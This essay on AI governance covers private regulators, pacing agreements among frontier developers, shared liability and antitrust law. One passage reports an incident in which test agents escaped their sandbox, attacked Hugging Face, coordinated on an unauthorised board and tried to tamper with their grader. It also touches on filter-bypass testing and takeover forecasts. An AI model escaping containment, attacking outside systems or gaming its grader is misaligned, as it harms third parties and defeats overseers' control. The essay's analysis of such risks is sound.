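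Competition for borrowers' fees seems to have made ratings worse, but competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors instead, made them better. Han Xia, a finance researcher, found in 2014 that after Egan-Jones began to rate a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of the same company became more responsive to its real credit risk.

Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the agencies, which they call a cautionary tale about regulators that the government didn't regulate. The law largely shielded the agencies from liability for errors, and nobody formally supervised them. Congress had begun to change this in 2006 by giving the Securities and Exchange Commission power to check the agencies' records and conflicts of interest. But it barred the commission from regulating their methods, so the commission couldn't tell an agency to stop using a bad model of the housing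 market.

### Advisers on London's junior stock market

Ball has pointed to AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, as a working example of competing private regulators. AIM opened in 1995 with few entry requirements of its own. Each company must hire a nominated adviser, or "nomad", usually a small investment bank, which decides whether the company is fit to join and guides it through the rules afterwards. Companies choose and pay their nomads and can switch. If a nomad resigns, the exchange suspends trading in the company's shares. The company then has a month to find another nomad before the exchange removes it from the market.

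Shareholders bear most of the losses when a nomad lets in a bad company, and they can look up which nomad approved it. AIM therefore comes closer to the conditions for useful competition than mortgage ratings did. Susanne Espenlaub, Arif Khurshed and Abdulkadir Mohamed found in 2012 that companies with a reputable nomad survived about two years longer on AIM than those with a less reputable one. They also found that AIM companies had survival rates broadly similar to those of newly listed companies in North America. The better nomads may simply have attracted better companies, but even then investors could learn something useful from the nomad's name.

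In a less favourable study, Joseph Gerakos, Mark Lang and Mark Maffett reported in 2013 that AIM companies failed more often and earned lower returns after listing than comparable companies on traditionally regulated exchanges. Small, young companies are risky anywhere, so researchers can disagree about which companies are comparable. Reputation seems to have helped investors choose between nomads without making AIM as safe as a conventional exchange.

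AIM also has a licensor, the exchange, which approves and inspects nomads and can fine or remove them. In 2007 it fined one of them, Nabarro Wells, £250,000 for not checking new companies carefully enough. One company that Nabarro Wells had brought to the market, Langbar International, claimed to own hundreds of millions of dollars in bank deposits that did not exist. The exchange earns fees from listed companies and competes with other exchanges to attract them, so it loses money if it makes its nomads too strict.

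Governments that license AI regulators could face a similar temptation, because they compete for data centres and jobs. Hadfield and Clark expect a company to use one private regulator in several countries, which gives small countries an influential neighbour to follow. In their example, country A licenses all seven regulators, B licenses the first six, and C accepts only the last four. A developer that wants to sell in all three countries has to choose the fourth, fifth or sixth. Large, demanding markets can therefore pull developers towards regulators they would otherwise avoid. But Hadfield and Clark concede that a developer could lobby B to accept its preferred regulator, and B's officials may give way if most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

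### How rivals changed the companies' own frameworks

AI developers don't need to shop for a lenient certifier as long as they write their own safety frameworks. Competition probably helped spread these frameworks, and later promises to give outside evaluators access, because companies could match one another's public commitments without having to stop selling anything. Companies have found it harder to keep commitments that might delay a model.

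In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It argued that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the other developer had done this, announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

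The argument is partly right. Somebody who can get help with a pathogen from an unprotected model has less need to defeat OpenAI's filters. But a second unprotected model still adds danger if it explains laboratory work better or reaches more people. The promise to remain more protective than the rival also gives little reassurance if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous questions and the rival's block 60%. OpenAI could let its filters fall to 70% and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent that. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

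Anthropic had given itself a similar option in October 2024, and in February 2026 it went further. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also began publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for its safety work.

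These reasons match the third row of Aster's table. A pause would be a heavy burden on Anthropic, its customers would gain little from it, and bystanders would gain less than they might hope because a rival would release a similar model anyway. The new reports are a much lighter burden. Anthropic might never have kept the old pledge, in which case the revision only made the company more honest about what it would do. Companies also have an incentive to blame competitors for changes they wanted to make anyway. But if OpenAI and Anthropic mean what they say, a minimum standard for every developer would remove their main reason for lowering their own standards.

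### Whether licences can stop the slide

A compulsory minimum is also the defenders' main answer to the fear of a race to the bottom. Hadfield and Freedman say that only a government can set a baseline for everyone, and that this baseline protects responsible developers from being undercut by less careful rivals. In *Regulatory Markets*, private regulators must all achieve the same required outcome to keep their licences, so they compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public. Officials would need to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, and regulators would have a reason to report a competitor that was cheating.

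If this worked, it would change Aster's choice. Both certifiers would have to prevent the same $800 million of harm, so Aster could safely choose whichever did it faster. But the plan depends on governments paying for supervision. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, which killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's supervision was inadequate.

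Ball's penalty also depends on supervision. Suppose a lenient regulator saves Aster $420 million, as in the example, and losing its protection from lawsuits would cost it $2 billion. Aster will avoid the lenient regulator only if it thinks the chance of the commission withdrawing that regulator's licence is above 21%. If the commission noticed laxity only after a disaster, companies would rarely think the chance was that high. The commission might also hesitate to withdraw the licence of a regulator that most of the industry used, because every client would lose its protection on the same day.

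### What the licensor would have to measure

A licensor could judge regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. If one regulator's cars crashed 40 times in ten million miles and another's crashed 20 times over the same distance on similar roads, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Even then, the licensor would have to allow for differences between clients, because a strict regulator that took on a dangerous manufacturer could have a worse record than a lenient one with careful clients.

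There are no accident data for the worst risks of frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Under their proposal, the government would appoint an expert group to decide whether a testing company's methods justify high confidence that a model can resist the best available attacks. The group would also interpret "high confidence" and the other key terms, and could develop more specific measures over time. This is a sensible way to begin, but the government would be licensing the company based on its methods because it could not yet observe the outcome.

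Ball's case for letting private bodies experiment adds to this difficulty. He wrote in his Hyperdimensional essay that people can state their goals for AI governance only in the vaguest terms. If so, a government commission would struggle to recognise which experiments were failing. Ball expects lawmakers to set specific targets, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, once there is more data. Until then, the commission would review an applicant's technical ability and look for negligence.

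Some minimum requirements are already measurable. China has a technical standard that tests generative AI with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, plus at least 500 that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These two limits work well together because a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything. But the rules behind the standard also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures obedience to censorship. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the cost and quality of AI systems.

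A licensor could measure safeguards against pathogens in a similar way by attacking the certified models itself. Suppose its specialists tried 1,000 new attacks on the models that each regulator had approved, and 3% succeeded against one regulator's models and 9% against another's. The second regulator would have to explain the difference or risk losing its licence. To separate each regulator's effect from the quality of its clients' original models, the specialists could repeat the attacks on versions from before the regulator required any changes. These tests would measure how easily people can get past the safeguards. The specialists would have to estimate separately how much a successful attack would help a would-be poisoner or terrorist.

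The licensor could also pay private regulators for every serious weakness they found in a model that a competitor had approved. Each regulator would then earn money by being stricter than its competitors, at least about their clients. Developers would object to giving several regulators access to their secrets, and the regulators might quietly agree to leave one another's clients alone. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators may collude, and that a kind of AI developed by only two or three companies will not provide enough business to keep several regulators competing.

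## Why few firms and catastrophic risk change the answer

Two or three developers may be too few to support a market in private regulators, but a small group can keep an agreement more easily. Suppose the imaginary developers Aster, Birch and Cedar agree to test every model for four weeks. If Aster launches after one week, the other two will probably notice, because they study its products and hire its former staff. Each would also lose enough customers to have a reason to respond. Among thirty developers, a breach could go unnoticed for months, and each firm might leave it to the others to complain.

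Safety practices can also spread quickly in a small industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that its lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate, so spreading them is a weak reason to accept a faster race.

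### When keeping an agreement pays

Economists analyse promises like the four-week rule as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice with every new generation of models. Let R be what a firm earns per generation while every firm keeps the agreement, T what it earns in the generation when it alone breaks the agreement, and P what it earns per generation once no firm keeps it. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one generation later. If d is 0.9, the firm values $1 billion in the next generation at $900 million now.

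Suppose all three firms keep the agreement until somebody breaks it, after which they never cooperate again. A firm that always keeps its word earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A firm that breaks it now earns T once and P in every later generation:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition

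d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R at $10 billion, T at $25 billion and P at $4 billion, d must be at least 15/21, or about 0.71. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 easily meets this condition, since keeping its promise is worth $100 billion to it and breaking the promise is worth $61 billion.

The temptation to break the agreement grows with the number of firms. If the firms share a market equally, and a firm that breaks the agreement takes every customer for one generation before competition wipes out all profits, then T is R multiplied by the number of firms, and P is zero. The required discount factor is 0.67 for three firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.97 for thirty.

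Slow detection also makes a breach more attractive. If the other firms take k generations to notice, the original agreement holds only if dᵏ is at least 0.71. When d is 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of three generations (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) but not four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### When a lead could end the race

This reasoning assumes there will always be another generation in which to punish a cheat. Some developers believe that one company's AI may soon improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. Suppose there is a 30% chance in each generation that a lead becomes decisive and the game ends. The firm's effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7). Keeping the promise is now worth about $27 billion and breaking it about $32 billion, so the agreement fails. These figures exclude the winner's gains from a decisive lead, which would make cheating even more attractive.

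With the other numbers unchanged, the agreement holds only if the chance of a decisive lead is below about 21%. Nobody knows the real chance, but executives act on what they believe it to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to build their successors and that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the leading laboratories signed a statement in July admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

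Early detection is the most practical remedy. Evaluators inside a company could report a broken promise while the model was still in training, before the company had earned anything from it. If that cut T from $25 billion to $15 billion, the required discount factor would fall to 0.45, and the agreement would hold even with a 30% chance of a decisive lead. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment about the pace of development.

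Retaliation against a firm that cheats is also unusually dangerous in AI. When a safety agreement collapses, the other firms punish the cheat by skipping their own safety tests, which exposes the public to more risk, whereas the collapse of a price-fixing cartel lowers prices for customers. A government fine would deter cheating without leading other firms to skip their tests.

### What all three firms would agree to allow

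Even if the firms always kept their agreements, they might agree on the wrong rule. Suppose Aster, Birch and Cedar are worth $1 trillion each, and each can make a risky release that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, a figure that includes the ruin of all three firms.

The extra risk from Aster's own release costs it an expected $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). If it acts alone, it will hold back only when the release would earn it less than that. But Birch's and Cedar's releases endanger Aster as well. A rule that stopped all three releases would save each firm $3 billion in expected losses, so all three would favour it as long as each gave up less than that. The expected harm to everybody from each release is $10 billion.

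| A firm's gain from its risky release | Each firm acting alone | Rule the firms would choose together | Best rule for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | Hold back | Forbid | Forbid |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | Release | Forbid | Forbid |
| $3 billion to $10 billion | Release | Allow | Forbid |
| Over $10 billion | Release | Allow | Allow |

A standards body can do a lot of good in the second row, where each firm would gain from a rule that binds all of them. In the third row, the firms would unanimously adopt a rule that allows releases whose harm to the world exceeds their earnings. That rule would be too lax even if independent auditors checked it perfectly and every member obeyed it. No voting procedure could correct it while only the firms voted, because all three would vote the same way.

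The result depends on the assumptions that the firms care only about money, all of them know the true risk, the risks of separate releases add up, and nobody else benefits from a release. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | A firm alone holds back below | The firms favour a ban below | Society favours a ban below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
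| Six firms worth $0.5 trillion each | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Three firms worth $3 trillion each | $3 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| The catastrophe ruins only the firm that caused it | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| The catastrophe costs $50 trillion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $50 billion |
| Each release also gives customers $4 billion of benefits they don't pay for | $1 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |

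Having fewer firms narrows the gap between what each would do alone and what they would agree on. It doesn't narrow the gap between their agreement and what is best for everyone else, which depends on how much of the total loss the firms would bear. Catastrophic risk is therefore a problem even for an industry that cooperates well. The firms can't lose more than everything they own, so beyond that point a larger catastrophe adds to society's losses but not to theirs.

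The last change is the most optimistic. If each release gave customers at least $7 billion in benefits they didn't pay for, such as new medicines, the firms' rule would be strict enough. But the people who get the medicines may not be the ones who accept the extra risk.

Executives would also live through the catastrophe or die in it. Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and he presumably cares about more than Anthropic's value. If executives count harm to strangers, they will favour a stricter rule than the tables suggest. But shareholders can replace them, and their successors might not count that harm. An optimistic developer may favour a laxer rule. If it believes the risk is a tenth of the true figure, it will favour a joint ban only when each firm would give up less than $300 million.

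### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

The threat of lawsuits normally makes a company take harm to strangers into account, but a court can't collect more than the company has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A person or firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful or to stay out of the dangerous activity.

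Friedman (2025) applies the idea to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. He cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for the hurricane damage but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic, and the victims would have to bear the rest.

Friedman proposes that if an AI company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, all the other frontier developers should pay the remainder. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, by charging the surviving insurers for its unpaid claims. Each AI developer's share would depend on how risky it was, as estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

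Suppose Aster causes $2 trillion of damage but the three companies' businesses survive. Aster pays the first $1 trillion, and Birch and Cedar pay the second. Together the firms bear the whole loss, so they would favour a joint rule whenever society would. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, they could pay only $3 trillion even if they sold everything, and they would again allow releases that earned them between $3 billion and $10 billion. If the catastrophe had already ruined them, as in the original example, shared liability would add nothing. The scheme is therefore most useful for disasters that one company could not pay for but the industry could.

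It would also change how the companies treat one another. Birch could lose $500 billion because of Aster's carelessness, so it would have reason to demand audits of Aster. Friedman also expects companies to share safety tools more freely. At present, a developer that invents a way to detect deceptive models earns little from it because competitors can copy it. If competitors' accidents could cost the developer money, it would gain by giving the method away.

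Aster might take more risks if others could end up paying for them. Friedman's simplest solution is to make Aster spend everything it has before anybody else pays. He also points out that the public already bears the loss when a company can't pay, and that moving the loss to Aster's rivals would at least put it on people who can watch Aster closely. But he hesitates to let a company go bankrupt, because a careless or hostile buyer might acquire its models. He suggests, as one alternative, a loan that Aster would have to repay from later profits.

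The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the plan. It uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than they measure its care. Aster could halve the danger from its models by testing them properly, and its share of the next company's bill would stay the same. Fixing this would require a measure of safety, and nobody yet has a reliable one for the worst risks. A start-up with a dangerous model and little money would leave the larger companies to pay almost everything, which would give them a reason they could defend publicly for keeping start-ups out.

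Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on courts finding the first company liable. After a pandemic, victims would have to prove that a particular model helped, and a person who used several models might have destroyed the records.

### Learning without a catastrophe

Engineers improved the rules for boilers, reactors and power grids by studying failures. Learning the same way from catastrophes on the scale of the three-firm example would cost $10 trillion each time, and there might be nobody left to revise the rules. A clean record is little help with such rare events, since a regulator would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that each carried less than a 0.1% chance of one.

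A near miss can provide some of the same information with much less harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment where they were supposed to work, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the program grading them. About 95% ran on an internal research model that the public had never used.

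Investigators learned from this incident, in which nobody was hurt, that large groups of agents can coordinate an attack nobody asked for and that a developer can fail to contain them. Amodei argues that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

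The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that agents escape and attack, multiplied by the chance that their attack succeeds on a catastrophic scale. The July break-in provides evidence about only the first. Amodei's estimate of the second is a forecast, and people can accept every fact about the break-in and still reject his forecast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, called such predictions irresponsible.

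People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Insulating foam had hit NASA's space shuttles on many flights that landed safely, and managers came to treat the strikes as a routine maintenance issue. In 2003 foam punched a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and seven astronauts died on the way home. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley later found in experiments that people often judge a near miss much like a success, and take more risk afterwards. An AI executive could similarly conclude from the July break-in that even a large escape does little damage.

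A standards body could make that mistake less likely by deciding on its response beforehand. Its rule might require a developer whose agents attack any system outside their test to stop that kind of training until outside investigators have explained why. Every other member would then have 30 days to report whether the same thing could happen in its own systems. Amodei says every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and notes that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. A written duty would be more reliable than leaving each company to decide whether a competitor's accident is relevant to it.

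Near misses are much less informative about biological weapons. A person who tries to make a pathogen with an AI model's help and fails in the laboratory will not report the failure. A developer can search its records for users who asked dangerous questions and see how far they got, but it can't tell from those records whether the users could have completed the work. Even a hundred break-ins by AI agents would not reveal how well a model coaches people in virology. Trials with harmless stand-in tasks are a better substitute for experience there, despite their cost.

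### Developers outside the agreement

The three-firm example had no outsiders, but SAFA would have many. Whether they undermine its rules depends on the type of danger. If Aster's agents might escape during training, stopping that training removes the danger they pose, whatever other developers do. Misuse is different, because someone who can't get dangerous help from Aster may get it elsewhere. If half the people blocked by Aster's filters switched to an outsider's model, a risky release by Aster would add only half as much danger as before. The harm the firms' releases added would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the firms would then favour a joint ban only if each gave up less than $1.5 billion.

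Outsiders also take customers while the members wait for their tests. In the repeated game, where R was $10 billion and d was 0.9, members would do better to break the agreement if outsiders' sales reduced R below about $6.1 billion and left T and P unchanged. The agreement could therefore survive a modest loss of business to Meta, but not a large one.

Meta sells into the same markets as SAFA's founders, so American or European law could require it to follow the same rules. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, create a more lasting problem. If Aster discovers that its filters are weak, it can repair them that afternoon, but an open-weight developer can't repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for Aster's. SAFA could offer to test them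 for free and limit its requirements to the most dangerous abilities, but without a law the developer could ignore the result.

Chinese developers are further out of reach. The third and last step in Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

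Under this plan, if the best Chinese models were eight months behind, American companies could spend up to eight months on extra testing before losing their lead. They couldn't regain that time unless export controls slowed their competitors or Chinese developers agreed to slow down too. Such an agreement would start badly, because each side would be asking the other to trust it while trying to get ahead. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, and said a safety framework without China was "not quite global".

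Incident reporting is a more realistic place for the United States and China to begin, because neither has to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning that a certain kind of agent tends to escape would help both countries, even if both kept building such agents as fast as they could.

### Whether a joint slowdown is legal

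An agreement is easier to keep among a few firms that watch one another and punish cheats, but cartels also have these features. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

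When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he raised the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let rival companies discuss some safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't believe the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

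The request soon met opposition. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors, but stressed that this was his personal opinion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, the Cohere chief who made the "cartel" accusation, accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few allied companies writing them under an antitrust waiver, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

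Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the three-firm example supports part of his complaint. A group of large developers would willingly accept rules that burden them little and outsiders a lot. Ferguson's suspicion is harder to reconcile with his own account of the market. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If he is right, a cartel would struggle to keep newcomers out, and a safety agreement would have to cover more and more firms.

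Amodei and OpenAI disagree less than their statements suggest, because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI's Lehane was talking about conversations on safety, while Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, which is much riskier legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly distinguishes sharing technical warnings from coordinating release dates or the pace of development.

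| What competitors agree to do | Protection under current law | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about vulnerabilities and attacks | A 2014 government statement and a 2015 law protect the sharing of cyber threat information | Other AI dangers may fall outside both |
| Test models jointly or develop common tests | A law on joint research can guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages | Companies may reveal their product plans |
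| Pause when a model crosses a danger threshold | The joint research law excludes agreements that restrict output | A court may treat the pause as an illegal limit on output |
| Slow the general pace of development | None specific to safety | The same, with no particular danger to justify it |

The joint research law in the table is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 Congress extended its protection to standards bodies, but only those with procedures such as openness, balance and appeals. The protection does not cover the companies that take part in these bodies' work. If SAFA remained a closed group of three developers, it would have a weaker claim to this protection than an open standards committee. It therefore has a legal reason, as well as a democratic one, to admit outsiders.

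Current and former officials of both parties have said that companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said in mid-September that none had asked and that the department was considering new guidance. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

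A friendly official can't stop private lawsuits, however. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable and, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for coordinated pacing and the other executives' public support for it. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and executives' praise for a rival's essay may not be enough to prove that.

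If challengers can show an agreement, precedent will make it difficult for the companies to defend it on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that a profession can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court might view a pause triggered by a specific failed test differently, but a company's lawyers couldn't promise that.

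Uncertainty about antitrust law can by itself discourage useful work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may explain that limit. He also identifies a possible antitrust problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping that promise would require an agreement with a competitor to produce less.

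There are several ways to reduce the risk without a broad exemption. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopt it, although its answer wouldn't bind a private plaintiff. The department and the FTC could also replace their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may be open to new ones even though he distrusts an exemption. For pauses, Felstead suggests that Congress amend the joint research law to allow limits on output that respond to a particular danger, expire after a set time and are open to review.

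An agency with power over the agreement would give the companies stronger protection from antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange used to fix the commissions its members charged, which would normally have been plainly illegal. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply, because Congress had put the commissions under the SEC's supervision. The SEC had used that authority to abolish the fixed commissions a few weeks earlier. An agency that supervised AI developers would need the same power to end a pause that protected the companies' profits more than the public.
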